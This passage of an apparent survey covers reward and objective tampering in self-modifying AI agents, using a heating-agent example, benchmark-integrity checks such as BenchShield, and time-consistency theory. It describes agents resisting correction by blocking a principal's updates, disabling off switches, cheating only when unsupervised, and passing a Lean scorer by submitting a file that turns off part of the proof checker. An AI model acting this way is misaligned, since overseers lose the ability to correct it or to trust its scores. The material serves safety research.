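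Here s_t is the state of the system. Krentsel and colleagues prove that no edit the agent makes can bypass this check or erase past records. The protection still depends on the test that G applies. By default, G tests whether the new version builds successfully, so a version that misreads its target could build and still pass.

The reference channel also has a gap. Exo preserves the full message history, including the principal's original instructions, but the editable part of the harness controls which messages the model sees. An agent could therefore stop consulting its target even though the record of it is intact. The protected part is also fairly large for a reference monitor. The core runtime that contains it has about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for the initial editable part.

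Razzhigaev and colleagues describe an agent with a written constitution whose first five principles it cannot delete or demote. The system loads the constitution on every pass through the task loop and blocks ordinary write tools from changing the files that govern the agent. Messages from the public cannot directly trigger a change to its code. The operator uses a separate authenticated channel, and a supervising program handles the stop command before the agent can process it. The owner chooses among three protection modes. The strictest blocks all edits to the agent's own code, the middle one protects the governing files, and the most permissive allows edits even to protected files if they pass review.

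In the longest documented deployment, the agent ran for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to its own code. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case in which it resisted shutdown. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one agent with no comparison group, and a boundary that nobody has seriously attacked may still be weak. They also compare how much of themselves other systems could modify. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, could change its prompts and skills but not its core code. The Darwin Gödel Machine could also rewrite its core code, and its versions survived based on their benchmark scores. In such a system, an agent that could edit the benchmark's scorer would control which of its successors survived.

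Yang arranges an agent's goals in five layers: fixed safety rules, a founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement objective that the agent draws from experience, and the current task. A lower layer may narrow a higher one but not override it. The agent may adopt a new subgoal on its own only if the subgoal stays within the approved limits, adds no permissions, has a measurable result and a limit on time or budget, and can be reversed. Services running under a separate administrative identity enforce the permissions, and the agent cannot write to these services.

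It can be hard to tell whether a subgoal narrows a goal or overrides it. The heating agent could pursue "save fuel this week" by insulating the pipes, which is a sensible refinement, or by letting the room drop to 15 degrees, which amounts to a new target. Something outside the agent has to make that judgement, so protecting the top layer alone isn't enough.

### Restoring a target after the agent has learned from another

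A principal who discovers an unauthorized edit can change the file back, but if the agent has stored memories in the meantime, its behaviour may not change back. Tallam (2026) tested this in *Layered Mutability* using a self-description, a text that tells a language model what kind of agent it is. The edit replaced instructions to answer carefully and acknowledge uncertainty with instructions to give short, decisive answers with few caveats.

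Tallam ran GPT-4.1 mini with the edited description through a series of conversations in which users preferred speed and confidence. The system decided what to remember. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memory. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers to five difficult tasks, such as deciding whether to install a security patch with incomplete information.

| Condition | Strength of the edited style | Match with the current description |
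|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Editing the description and adding memory raised the score for the edited style by 5 points, of which 3.4 (68%) remained after the restoration.

The cause is uncertain, because the remembered conversations showed users asking for quick, confident answers, and the agent may have been following their wishes rather than its old description. Tallam then ran a pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using ten tasks and a fixed memory of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers. This time Tallam measured how much each answer differed in meaning from the one given with the original description and no memory. After the restoration, this difference was on average nearly 80% as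 large as before.

This apparently strong persistence may have another cause, because the memory in the pilot had nothing to do with the edited style. Adding almost any text to a model's input might move its answers by a similar amount. Tallam says the pilot cannot separate this effect from a lasting influence of the edit, and no condition in either experiment both restored the description and cleared the memory. A planned follow-up includes that condition and one with neutral filler text of the same length.

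On either explanation, restoring one file did not return the agent to its earlier state. A cautious principal would also return the memory to a version saved before the edit, which is possible in systems such as Exo that keep earlier versions.

### Checking that the boundary held

A well-designed lock can still fail on a particular run, perhaps because of a wrong file permission or a crash at a bad moment. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether the boundary between an agent and its scorer held during a benchmark run. The system collects evidence from the software that runs the test, because the agent's transcript leaves out facts such as which files the scorer read.

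The check starts with a declaration of which resources belong to the agent, which belong to the scorer, and what work the agent may hand over. Before the run, the system traces every path by which the agent could influence the score. During the run, it records when the agent sees or changes a protected resource, when work crosses the boundary, when the scorer runs, where the score comes from, and what information the agent gets back. It then checks these events against six rules.

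- The agent must not see hidden material, such as the test answers.
- The agent must not control anything that belongs to the scorer.
- Only declared work may pass from the agent to the scorer.
- The score must come from the trusted scorer.
- A crash, a timeout or an unreadable result must not count as a pass.
- Nothing protected may leak out through logs or carry over into a later run.

A seventh question is whether a passing result means that the agent did the intended task, and there is no mechanical test for this. Language models examine the relevant evidence and label it, but they cannot alter the recorded events.

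Each run receives one of four verdicts. *Checked* means the available evidence satisfies all the checks. *VectorExposed* means a way to cheat existed but there is no evidence that the agent used it, while *AgentViolation* means the agent used one or tried to. *Inconclusive* means the evidence is missing or contradictory. For the heating agent, a writable target file would make the verdict VectorExposed even if the agent had heated the room to 21 degrees without changing the file.

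Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 144 runs. Of the 60 in which an agent deliberately cheated, it identified 50 and labelled 8 inconclusive, 2 merely exposed and none Checked. It also wrongly flagged 3 of the 50 honest runs on tasks where cheating was possible. When it gave a verdict, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 36% for a language model that was given only the transcript, the task and the result. The checks on recorded events took less than two minutes and needed no language model, while the full process cost about $5 to $10 per run.

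They also estimated how many known exploits various kinds of isolation would have prevented. Running the scorer in a separate environment would have prevented the most. For each of the first four rules, it would have closed the known routes in 82 to 95% of the tasks where agents had broken that rule. Making the task files read-only would have closed about a third of the routes to control over the scorer's resources. No form of isolation would have helped with crashes that counted as passes, or with scorers that tested the wrong thing.

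In one case from Terminal-Bench 3, an agent got past an isolated scorer. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. It submitted an invalid proof, along with a file that turned off part of the proof checker. The scorer ran in a separate environment, but it applied the file and awarded full marks. The agent never touched the scorer's own files, because the setting was part of the work it was allowed to submit. A heating agent could do much the same if its daily report contained settings that the reward program loaded.

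BenchShield's verdicts depend on the integrity of the host computer, the operating system, the software that isolates the agent, and BenchShield's own checking code. A flaw in any of them could let a bad run pass.

### How far isolation can go

The evidence so far gives some support to Everitt and colleagues' prediction that isolation will not keep up with agents' capabilities indefinitely. Isolation always depends on parts that the designer has assumed to be secure. RewardHackingAgents excluded attacks on the operating system from its scope, but a capable agent could still attempt them. Zheng and colleagues found known exploits in two tasks that worked through the control software of the container meant to isolate the agent. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that some early test runs had inherited the operator's home directory, which let the agent put files on the operator's real desktop.

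The lock also doesn't remove the heating agent's motive to change the target. Lowering it to 15 would still earn the agent 36 points, 3 more than honest heating, so the agent has a reason to look for a flaw in the target service, steal the householder's key, or persuade the householder to send a signed instruction. The service will accept a signed instruction however the agent obtained it.

One reason to build the lock anyway is that it blocks the easy ways to tamper. The unscripted agents in RewardHackingAgents used the easiest, which was to edit a file in their own folder, and a clean copy of the evaluator was enough to defeat the tampering. A lock also prevents accidents, such as an agent deleting the target file to free up disk space, which removing the agent's motive to tamper would not prevent.

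A lock also makes tampering easier to recognize. An agent with write access can change 21 to 15 in one step that looks like routine file maintenance. If it has to forge a signature or break out of its container, the attempt is hard to mistake for ordinary work and will often leave traces in a log. The log is useful only if the agent can't alter it, and an agent capable of defeating the whole system could erase the evidence.

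The disagreement depends on how quickly a fixed lock becomes less effective as the agents attacking it improve, which none of these experiments measured. That rate would matter less for an agent that gained nothing by changing its target, because getting better at breaking locks would give it no more reason to try.

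## Making the agent judge plans by its present target

A designer can remove the heating agent's reason to break its lock by changing how the agent scores its plans. The agent still predicts what each plan would do to the room, but it compares every predicted temperature with its present target, 21 degrees, even if the plan would change the target later. The agent then gains nothing by lowering the target and leaving the room at 15. To see what this achieves without a lock, suppose the agent can write to the target file at any time.

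### The change of formula

Everitt and colleagues call this design current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. A broader name is *current-objective optimization*. Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, θ_t the target in force at that time, and R(S_t; θ) the reward that the state earns under a target θ. An ordinary agent planning at time k for all the steps up to m tries to maximize the expected value of

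Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; θ_t)

whereas a current-objective agent tries to maximize the expected value of

Σ_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; θ_k)

Under the ordinary formula, the agent can raise the reward for a later step by changing either the state or the target at that step. Under the current-objective formula, every reward depends on θ_k, which already has its value when the agent chooses what to do. (Homeostatic reward is a fall in the deficit, so here the state has to include the previous temperature as well as the latest one.)

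The agent plans in a loop:

1. It reads the target from the file and keeps a copy.
2. It simulates the temperatures that each plan would lead to, including the effects of any edit to the file.
3. It scores those temperatures against the copy.
4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again by reading the file.

If the planner looked up the target at every simulated step, it would find the lowered value in the simulated file and still award the edit 36 points. If it never reread the real file, the principal could not change the target.

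According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, the design is easiest to implement when the agent knows its reward function. Having to learn the function, or to learn to predict the room, adds sources of error.

### Three ways to score an edit

The original reward program calculates each deficit from the target at that moment, which is why lowering the target to 15 pays 36 points.

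This calculation compares deficits measured from two different targets. A programmer might correct it so that both deficits in a step use that step's target. Lowering the target would then earn no points, because the temperature has not changed and the two deficits are equal. But the correction opens a worse loophole. Suppose the room has reached 21 degrees. The agent raises the target to 30, which carries no penalty, and heats the room to 30. The deficit falls from 81 to 0, so the agent earns 81 points less 4.5 for effort. It then lowers the target to 21, again without penalty, and cools the room to 21. If cooling takes as much effort as heating, this earns another 76.5 points. The agent gains 153 points from the full cycle and can repeat it for as long as it runs.

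The original program didn't have this loophole, because it deducted 81 points for raising the target. The correction removed both that penalty and the reward for lowering the target. Limiting the target would reduce the gain but not eliminate it. With a ceiling of 25 degrees, each leg of the trip would still earn 14 points.

If the agent judges the whole plan by its present target, both problems disappear. Heating still earns 33 points. Lowering the target to 15 and leaving the boiler off earns 0, since the room stays 6 degrees from the present target of 21. The round trip to 30 loses 9 points, all from effort.

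| Plan | Target of each moment | That step's target for both deficits | Present target throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat from 15 to 21 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Lower the target to 15, boiler off | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower the target to 18, heat to 18 | 34.5 | 7.5 | 25.5 |
| With the room at 21: target to 30, heat, target back to 21, cool | −9 | 153 | −9 |

The present-target rule doesn't use the file's later contents to compute the score. An edit can therefore affect the score only by affecting the temperature, and here no edit leads to a better temperature than heating without editing the file.

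### Where the idea came from

The rule grew out of work on programs that can rewrite themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may change any part of its own code, including the utility function it uses to value outcomes. Before making a change, the program must prove that making it now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to look for better changes. The proof starts from axioms that describe the program's hardware, its initial code and what is known about its surroundings.

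Schmidhuber considered whether a Gödel machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that assigned huge rewards. It could not, because it would first have to prove that the replacement was useful according to its existing function. The proof must also account for everything the rewritten program would do, including its own later rewrites. As a result, the machine cannot make an improvement unless it can prove that the change is useful. The much later Darwin Gödel Machine, named after it, relies on benchmark scores instead of proofs.

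In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued informally that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because a later self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring analyzed self-modifying agents mathematically in 2011. That year Daniel Dewey argued that agents built to maximize reward would obtain it whether or not they did what their designers intended. Dewey proposed instead an agent that weights a pool of possible utility functions according to what it observes.

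In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proved a version of Omohundro's argument. At each step, Hibbard's agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow from then on, and it values every candidate policy by its existing utility function. Hibbard showed that the agent always keeps its policy if it discounts the future at a constant rate, if the environment can neither read nor write its program, and if it switches policy only for a strict improvement.

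The last assumption matters because many changes to a program make no difference to its expected utility. Hibbard's agent stays as it is whenever there is a tie, but a real agent might break ties in some other way.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) removed the assumption about ties. In one of its models, the agent chooses an ordinary action at each step, along with any utility function it likes for the next step. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, so an agent that leaves its utility function unchanged under these conditions should also do so when it has fewer opportunities to change it.

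They compared three agents that differ in which utility function the agent uses to evaluate the future and which policy it expects to follow. Below, u_t is the utility function at the time of planning, γ is the discount factor, and each agent maximizes the expected value of the sum.

| Agent | Sum, for k from t onwards | Expects its later actions to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Σ γ^(k−t) u_{k+1} | Its present policy |
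| Ignorant | Σ γ^(k−t) u_t | Its present policy |
| Realistic | Σ γ^(k−t) u_t | Whatever policy it will then have |

The hedonistic agent values each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that, because utilities lie between 0 and 1, an optimal policy is to install a function that always returns 1. This gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does in the world. The heating agent is hedonistic when its reward program judges each moment by the target it has at that moment.

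After such an edit the agent may be harmless, or it may care only about staying switched on. Ring and Orseau examined the second, worse possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, where they gave a reward-seeking agent control over its own inputs and allowed the environment to overwrite its program. They argued that in a simplified case, where the only possible replacement is a program that always takes the same action, the best policy for collecting reward is the same as the best policy for survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the danger begins before any edit, because an agent that expects to be able to tamper later already has a reason to protect itself, gain power and behave well enough to avoid suspicion. Both are theoretical arguments about very capable planners.

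An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but ignores how a modification would change its later behaviour. It therefore gives a plan the same value whichever utility function the plan would install. Because it is indifferent to modifying itself, it may do so by accident, for instance by damaging its own circuits while pursuing something else.

A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it predicts what its modified self would do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts acts optimally by the original utility function. In the proof, the agent considers a successor that would act badly after one observation. After every other observation, the successor does no better than the agent would have, and the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability. Installing the successor therefore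 has a lower expected value than changing nothing, so an optimal agent won't install it. The same argument applies to each successor it does install.

The agent may still make harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves the same way. The guarantee covers only the situations its own actions lead to, so a successor could behave badly in situations that never arise.

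Everitt, Filan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives rewards for legal moves and for winning, but a bug also lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent types the command and then needs only to stop anyone from undoing it. A realistic agent foresees that, with a constant utility, it would have no reason to play well and would lose games, which gives it a reason not to type the command.

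The theorem doesn't stop the realistic agent from hacking the chess program so that it reports victories. This is input tampering, and a fixed utility function doesn't prevent it if the function relies on the falsified report. Ring and Orseau make the same point about the Gödel machine. To address this, Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of on its raw observations. In one of his examples, an agent scores a point whenever its previous action matches a variable in its environment. It observes this variable directly, but it can also overwrite the observation. It averages 0.875 points per step if it leaves the observation alone, but 0.5 if it keeps overwriting it, because it can then no longer track the variable. Similarly, the heating agent would gain nothing from the lamp if it scored the room's predicted temperature instead of the predicted reading,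 provided its model distinguished the two.

The guarantee also depends on the agent behaving optimally. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that it fails for agents of limited rationality. For example, an agent that slightly misjudges the effects of an edit might change its target from 21 to 20.8, and it would then judge later edits by 20.8. No learned agent is perfectly rational, so a real agent may only approach the ideal that the theorem describes.

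### The householder wants 18 degrees

Suppose the room is at 15, the target is 21, and the householder is about to change the target to 18. A realistic agent predicts that after the change it will heat the room only to 18. Judged by the target of 21, this reduces the deficit from 36 to 9 and takes 1.5 points of effort, so allowing the change scores 25.5. If the agent prevents the change, it can heat the room to 21 and score 33. It would therefore give up as many as 7.5 points to prevent the change, perhaps by blocking the message from the householder's phone.

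If the householder succeeds, the agent will defend the new target of 18 just as firmly. By that target, heating the room to 18 is worth 7.5 points, while heating it to 21 is worth −3, because the room ends up as far above 18 as it started below. The agent would now give up as much as 10.5 points to prevent its target from being changed back to 21.

A conflict between what an agent wants now and what it will want later is called *time-inconsistency*, or TI. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling it. A *TI-considering* agent, which is the same as the realistic agent, takes the conflict into account when it plans. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its present target will guide all its later actions, an idea they took from work by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

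The TI-ignoring heating agent expects to heat the room to 21 whether or not the householder changes the target, so it values both outcomes at 33. It therefore won't give up even a hundredth of a point to block or encourage the change. Once the file contains 18, the agent reads that number at the start of its next round of planning and heats the room to 18.

The agent may have an accurate model of the householder and be able to report that the target will soon be 18, but it doesn't use that prediction when it scores its plans. Everitt, Filan and colleagues make a similar remark about their ignorant agent, which uses the same scoring rule.

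This indifference has a drawback. Suppose a failing disk is about to change the target from 21 to 15. The TI-considering agent predicts that it would then leave the boiler off, which is worth 0, so it would give up as many as 33 points to prevent the fault. The TI-ignoring agent wouldn't make a backup even if it took almost no effort. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that an agent with a related design has an incentive to block physical processes that would corrupt its reward function. That agent also avoids creating successors whose reward functions differ in ways that would make them act differently. By the same test, a heating agent could convert its target from 21 degrees Celsius to 69.8 degrees Fahrenheit, because it would still act the same way.

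The TI-ignoring agent also doesn't prepare for changes it knows are coming. If the householder announces that the target will drop to 18 at noon, the agent may heat the room to 21 at five to twelve and then have to cool it again, using 4.5 points of effort when 1.5 would have been enough. An agent whose objective accounts for future updates could avoid this waste.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated the ignorant agent as defective, yet five years later an agent with the same scoring rule appeared as a reasonable option. The difference lies in how one measures success. In their 2016 theorems, they measured it by the agent's original utility function, assuming that this function expresses what the designers want. Defending a target of 21 is useful if 21 is the right temperature, but it obstructs the designers if 21 was a mistake. Everitt, Filan and colleagues were aware of this, and listed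 resistance to correction among the realistic agent's faults, along with two others. An agent that learns its values by changing its utility function will want to stop learning, and one that tries random actions to explore may switch exploration off, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility.

### Three claims and their assumptions

Everitt and colleagues state what each design achieves as claims about instrumental goals.

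- Claim 1: A standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. (One exception is an agent whose function already gives every state the maximum reward.)
- Claim 2: If the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have for it is to preserve it.
- Claim 3: If the reward function is private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it.

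The claims follow from causal influence diagrams. For the TI-considering agent, Everitt and colleagues treat the agent at each moment as a separate decision-maker with its own reward. One path through the next target remains:

action now → next target → next action → later temperature → reward judged by the present target

The agent can gain by influencing its next target only because that target will guide its next action, and it does best if that action serves its present target. In the TI-ignoring agent's diagram, the present target guides both the present action and the next one. No path leads from the next target to a reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by influencing it.

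Both arguments depend on the diagrams leaving out the arrows identified in the three assumptions. Everitt and colleagues call these assumptions easy to overlook and doubt that they hold completely in many settings.

*Private* means that the target affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if somebody else can read the target. Suppose a program that manages the whole building inspects each flat's target and rations fuel to any flat set above 20, leaving it only enough to reach 18 degrees. The heating agent can then earn 25.5 if it keeps its target at 21. If it writes 20 into the file, it gets a full supply and its later self heats the room to 20, which is worth 32.5 by the present target of 21. A TI-considering agent therefore lowers its target, even though it judges the plan by its present one. A TI-ignoring agent also lowers its target, mistakenly expecting that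 it will then heat the room to 21.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) examines the same failure on a larger scale. If others can at least partly observe an advanced agent's utility function, the agent may have reason to change it in order to cooperate, bargain, make credible promises or threats, or resist blackmail. Software agents increasingly deal with one another, and some can inspect each other's settings, so privacy may be the hardest of the three assumptions to satisfy.

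Targets are *uninformative* if they reveal nothing about how the world will behave. Suppose the room loses heat faster when people are at home, because they open the doors. The agent could change the target to 10 and see whether anyone corrects it. From a quick correction, it could infer that someone is home and that it should start heating early. A TI-considering agent might find this experiment worthwhile, but a TI-ignoring agent has no use for it, because it plans as if its later self will not see the later targets. Claim 3 therefore does not need this assumption.

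*State-based* means that the reward at each moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, not on the agent's target at the time. A programmer can break this assumption with a small choice of wording. The stored objective "keep the room at 21 degrees" refers only to the room, but "keep the room at the temperature in the file" also refers to whatever the file will contain later. With the second wording, an agent that judges its plans by its present objective can still find that lowering the number to 15 earns 36 points.

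In September 2026, Clark still cited the 2016 and 2021 results for the conditions under which the incentive to tamper disappears. The results apply to a particular system only if it meets those conditions, so someone has to check each one. For the privacy condition, that means finding out which other programs and people can read the target and what they do with the information.

### The rocks and diamonds again

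In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent's objective rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds until the user corrects it. When two rocks and one diamond are available, a TI-considering agent uses that starting objective to evaluate its options.

| What the agent does first | What its later self collects | Value per step by the starting objective |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and the parameter tiles | Two rocks | 2 |
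| Flips the diamond parameter | Two rocks and the diamond | 1 |
| Visits the user | The diamond | −1 |

The agent therefore avoids the user, leaves the parameters alone and collects rocks. Its detour around the user still counts as tampering, even though it has not edited its objective.

An optimal TI-ignoring agent collects the diamond, as the user wants. At first it sets out to gather rocks, and it expects 2 points per step whether or not it meets the user. The user stands directly below the agent's starting square, and there is a wall to the right, so the short way out leads past the user. The agent takes this route, the user corrects the parameters, and the agent plans its next move by the corrected objective.

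This success depended partly on the layout. The agent would not have made a detour to be corrected, so if the user had stood in a far corner, it would have kept collecting rocks. If a parameter tile had been on its route, the agent would not have made a detour to avoid it either, and could have changed its objective by accident.

### Choosing between the two

Which design is better depends on whether accidents or blocked updates are the greater danger. A space probe that is out of contact for months might do better with a TI-considering design, because nobody can repair a corrupted target and nobody is likely to want a new one in the meantime. The TI-ignoring design is a more natural choice for a household heating agent, whose principal changes the target every week and can notice a fault within hours.

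A lock is more useful with a TI-ignoring agent than with a TI-considering one. The TI-ignoring agent's main weakness is that it does nothing about disk errors and careless edits, and a protected target service with backups can deal with those. A TI-considering agent wants to prevent changes to its target. The lock keeps it from writing to the target, but it may still prevent an update by hiding the phone, delaying a message or misreporting how cold the room is. The principal would have to secure the whole route by which an update arrives, including their own judgement.

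TI-ignoring agents can also be simpler to program, since they don't have to predict how a new target would change their later behaviour. But they optimize for a future that may not happen, which can complicate training.

Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA are naturally TI-considering and that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. SARSA estimates the value of an action from the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates can reflect the effects of later changes in behaviour. Q-learning uses the best next action by its current estimates, whether or not the agent takes it. A designer could therefore determine whether an agent resists correction by choosing a standard algorithm, without having considered the question.

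## Applying the rule when the reward model and world model are learned

The heating agent can judge its plans by its present target because it can read the number 21 from a file and simulate the room reliably. Many trained agents can do neither. They use experience to estimate which actions bring reward, and sometimes what effects those actions have. Every new experience can change these estimates, so such an agent can acquire a lower target just by learning from the wrong experience.

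### What standard algorithms learn to ignore

Q-learning and SARSA both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. When the agent takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

where α sets the speed of learning and γ is the discount factor. SARSA replaces the maximum with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the agent's next action, so a change of policy affects its update but not Q-learning's. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a corrective term that makes SARSA ignore such a change too.

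Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose selected action may differ from the one that takes place, for example, because a supervisor overrides it or a motor is damaged. Sarsa has two versions in this setting. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that took place, and Virtual Sarsa uses one drawn from the agent's policy.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa, if it has a stable solution, allows for modifications at later steps but not at the current one. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and favour those that get the most reward, can adapt to modifications at any step.

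The experiments compared the algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky, after which 90% of its moves are random.

| Algorithm | Modifications it allows for | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | No | Yes |
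| Virtual Sarsa | None | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Later ones | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | All | Yes | No |

No algorithm did well in both tests, because an agent that plans for interference avoids the whisky but also disables the switch. Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the original versions of the tests, had suggested that Q-learning ignores interference because it is *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn about a policy other than the one it follows. But Virtual Sarsa also ignores interference, even though it learns about its own policy.

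In a third test, the agent could do a task either in simulation or in reality, where the reward was higher. Cheating earned an extra point in both places. Before the agent could act in reality, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the policy cheated in simulation, the supervisor aborted the task and the agent lost 3 points. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to cheat and got caught. Those trained with Empirical Sarsa stayed in the simulation and cheated there, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved honestly in simulation and cheated in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents that got caught may be preferable, even though they earned the least, because they made the flaw in the reward obvious.

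A change of target also alters an agent's later actions, so these results suggest how agents trained by each algorithm would respond to such a change. A heating agent trained by Q-learning would have no reason to hide the householder's phone, whereas one trained by Empirical Sarsa might. But Q-learning does not stop the agent from lowering its own target. If the agent earns 36 points by writing 15 into the file, the update includes those points as r, and the agent learns to do it again.

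The convergence proofs are also limited to agents that store a separate value for every state and action and keep trying every combination. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In another experiment, REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, behaved unlike any of the other four algorithms. Langlois and Everitt did not establish how it behaves in general.

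### Filtering experiences before learning from them

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the present-objective rule to learning. Its method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent. The agent learns from the experience only if, by its present estimates, doing so would not make its behaviour worse.

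MCVL works with learners that store their experiences and train on samples from the store. Each stored item, called a transition, consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The agent has a reward model, which predicts the immediate reward for an action, and a value function, which estimates the total reward to come. For each new transition, it takes these steps:

1. It compares the reward it received with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the transition without further checks, which saves computation.
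2. Otherwise, it copies its networks twice and trains both copies for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without.
3. It simulates the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison.
4. It stores the transition if the policy trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the task.
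5. It then trains as usual on the stored transitions, which updates both the value function and the reward model.

The score for a simulated run of n steps is

Ĝ = Σ_{t=0}^{n−1} γ^t R_ψ(s_t, a_t) + γ^n Q_θ(s_n, a_n)

where R_ψ is the reward model and Q_θ is the value function, which covers everything after the run ends.

For example, the heating agent might have trained for weeks with the target file locked when the lock fails and it happens to write 15 into the file. It receives 36 points, but its reward model predicted about 0, so it runs the full check. The copy trained without this transition heats the room to 21 and scores 33 (ignoring discounting). The copy trained with it writes 15, leaves the boiler off and scores about 0, so the agent discards the transition.

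The filter controls what the agent learns but doesn't block its actions, so the file already contains 15 by the time the check runs. In the experiments, restarting the task undid such damage, but in a real house something else would have to restore the target.

The copies need enough training for the new transition to change their behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues found that comparing the policy before and after a single update did not reliably prevent cheating. The policy changes only after the value function starts to assign a higher value to the new behaviour, and by then the estimates used to evaluate the policy do too. They trained each copy for 5,000 to 10,000 updates in six of their seven tasks.

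### The guarantee and its margin

Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π under the intended reward, and Ĵ(π) the agent's score for it. If the two differ by at most ε for both copies' policies, the filter has two properties:

- If learning from the transition would lower the true return by more than 2ε, the agent discards it.
- If learning from the transition would raise the true return by more than 2ε, the agent keeps it.

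The margin is 2ε because the agent may overestimate one policy by ε and underestimate the other by ε. With an exact simulation and enough runs, ε is at most

(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γ^n × ε_Q

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors that the reward model and the value function make for any state and action.

Most of the grid-world tests used γ = 0.95 and n = 30. With a reward error of 0.01 and a value error of 0.5, the bound is 15.7 × 0.01 + 0.215 × 0.5, or about 0.26, so the margin is about 0.53. If the true return is 10 without the transition and 9.4 with it, the agent will discard the transition. If the true return with it is 9.6, the agent may keep it. Shortening the simulated runs to 10 steps would widen the margin to 0.76, because the score would depend more on the value function, which is less accurate than the reward model.

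It is hard to know whether ε is small in practice. The reward model has to be accurate even in states where the agent cheats, but its starting data contain no cheating, by design. The heating agent's model would have to predict that leaving the room cold earns no reward even when the file contains 15, a combination it has never been trained on.

The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. Each accepted transition in a series could lose up to 0.53 and would slightly alter the estimates used to judge the next one. However, Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be narrower than 2ε, because the same networks score both policies and many of their errors should cancel out.

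### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds for each.

| Task | Intended work | Way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | Keep moving the box down to collect a bonus |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | Cross the cell when no supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | Use a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
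| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds, not rocks, to the goal area | Flip a switch that makes rocks worth 10 points |
| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a given point | Hold the tip in a hidden region for 15 steps to earn 50 points |
| Ant | Make a legged robot walk forwards | Hit the ground hard at speed, which triggers a sensor fault that adds reward |
| HalfCheetah | Make a running robot go fast | Run with its front tip near the ground, which triggers another sensor fault |

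The experiments compared MCVL with three other agents. The first was the ordinary learner without the filter. It used a neural-network version of Q-learning in the grid worlds and a related method, TD3, for the robots. The second, the Oracle, was the same learner trained on the true reward. The third stopped learning after its initial training.

The ordinary learners cheated, while MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle on all seven tasks. On the robot tasks it did much better than the agent that had stopped learning, so the filter let useful experience through. In a version of Box Moving where the bonus did not conflict with the task, MCVL rejected nothing and learned the best policy.

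In another comparison, Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter, fixed the reward model after the initial training, and let the agent learn from every transition using that model's predictions. This agent matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks, which makes the filter look less essential. On those five, it was enough to keep new experience from changing the reward model, much like giving the agent a private copy of its target.

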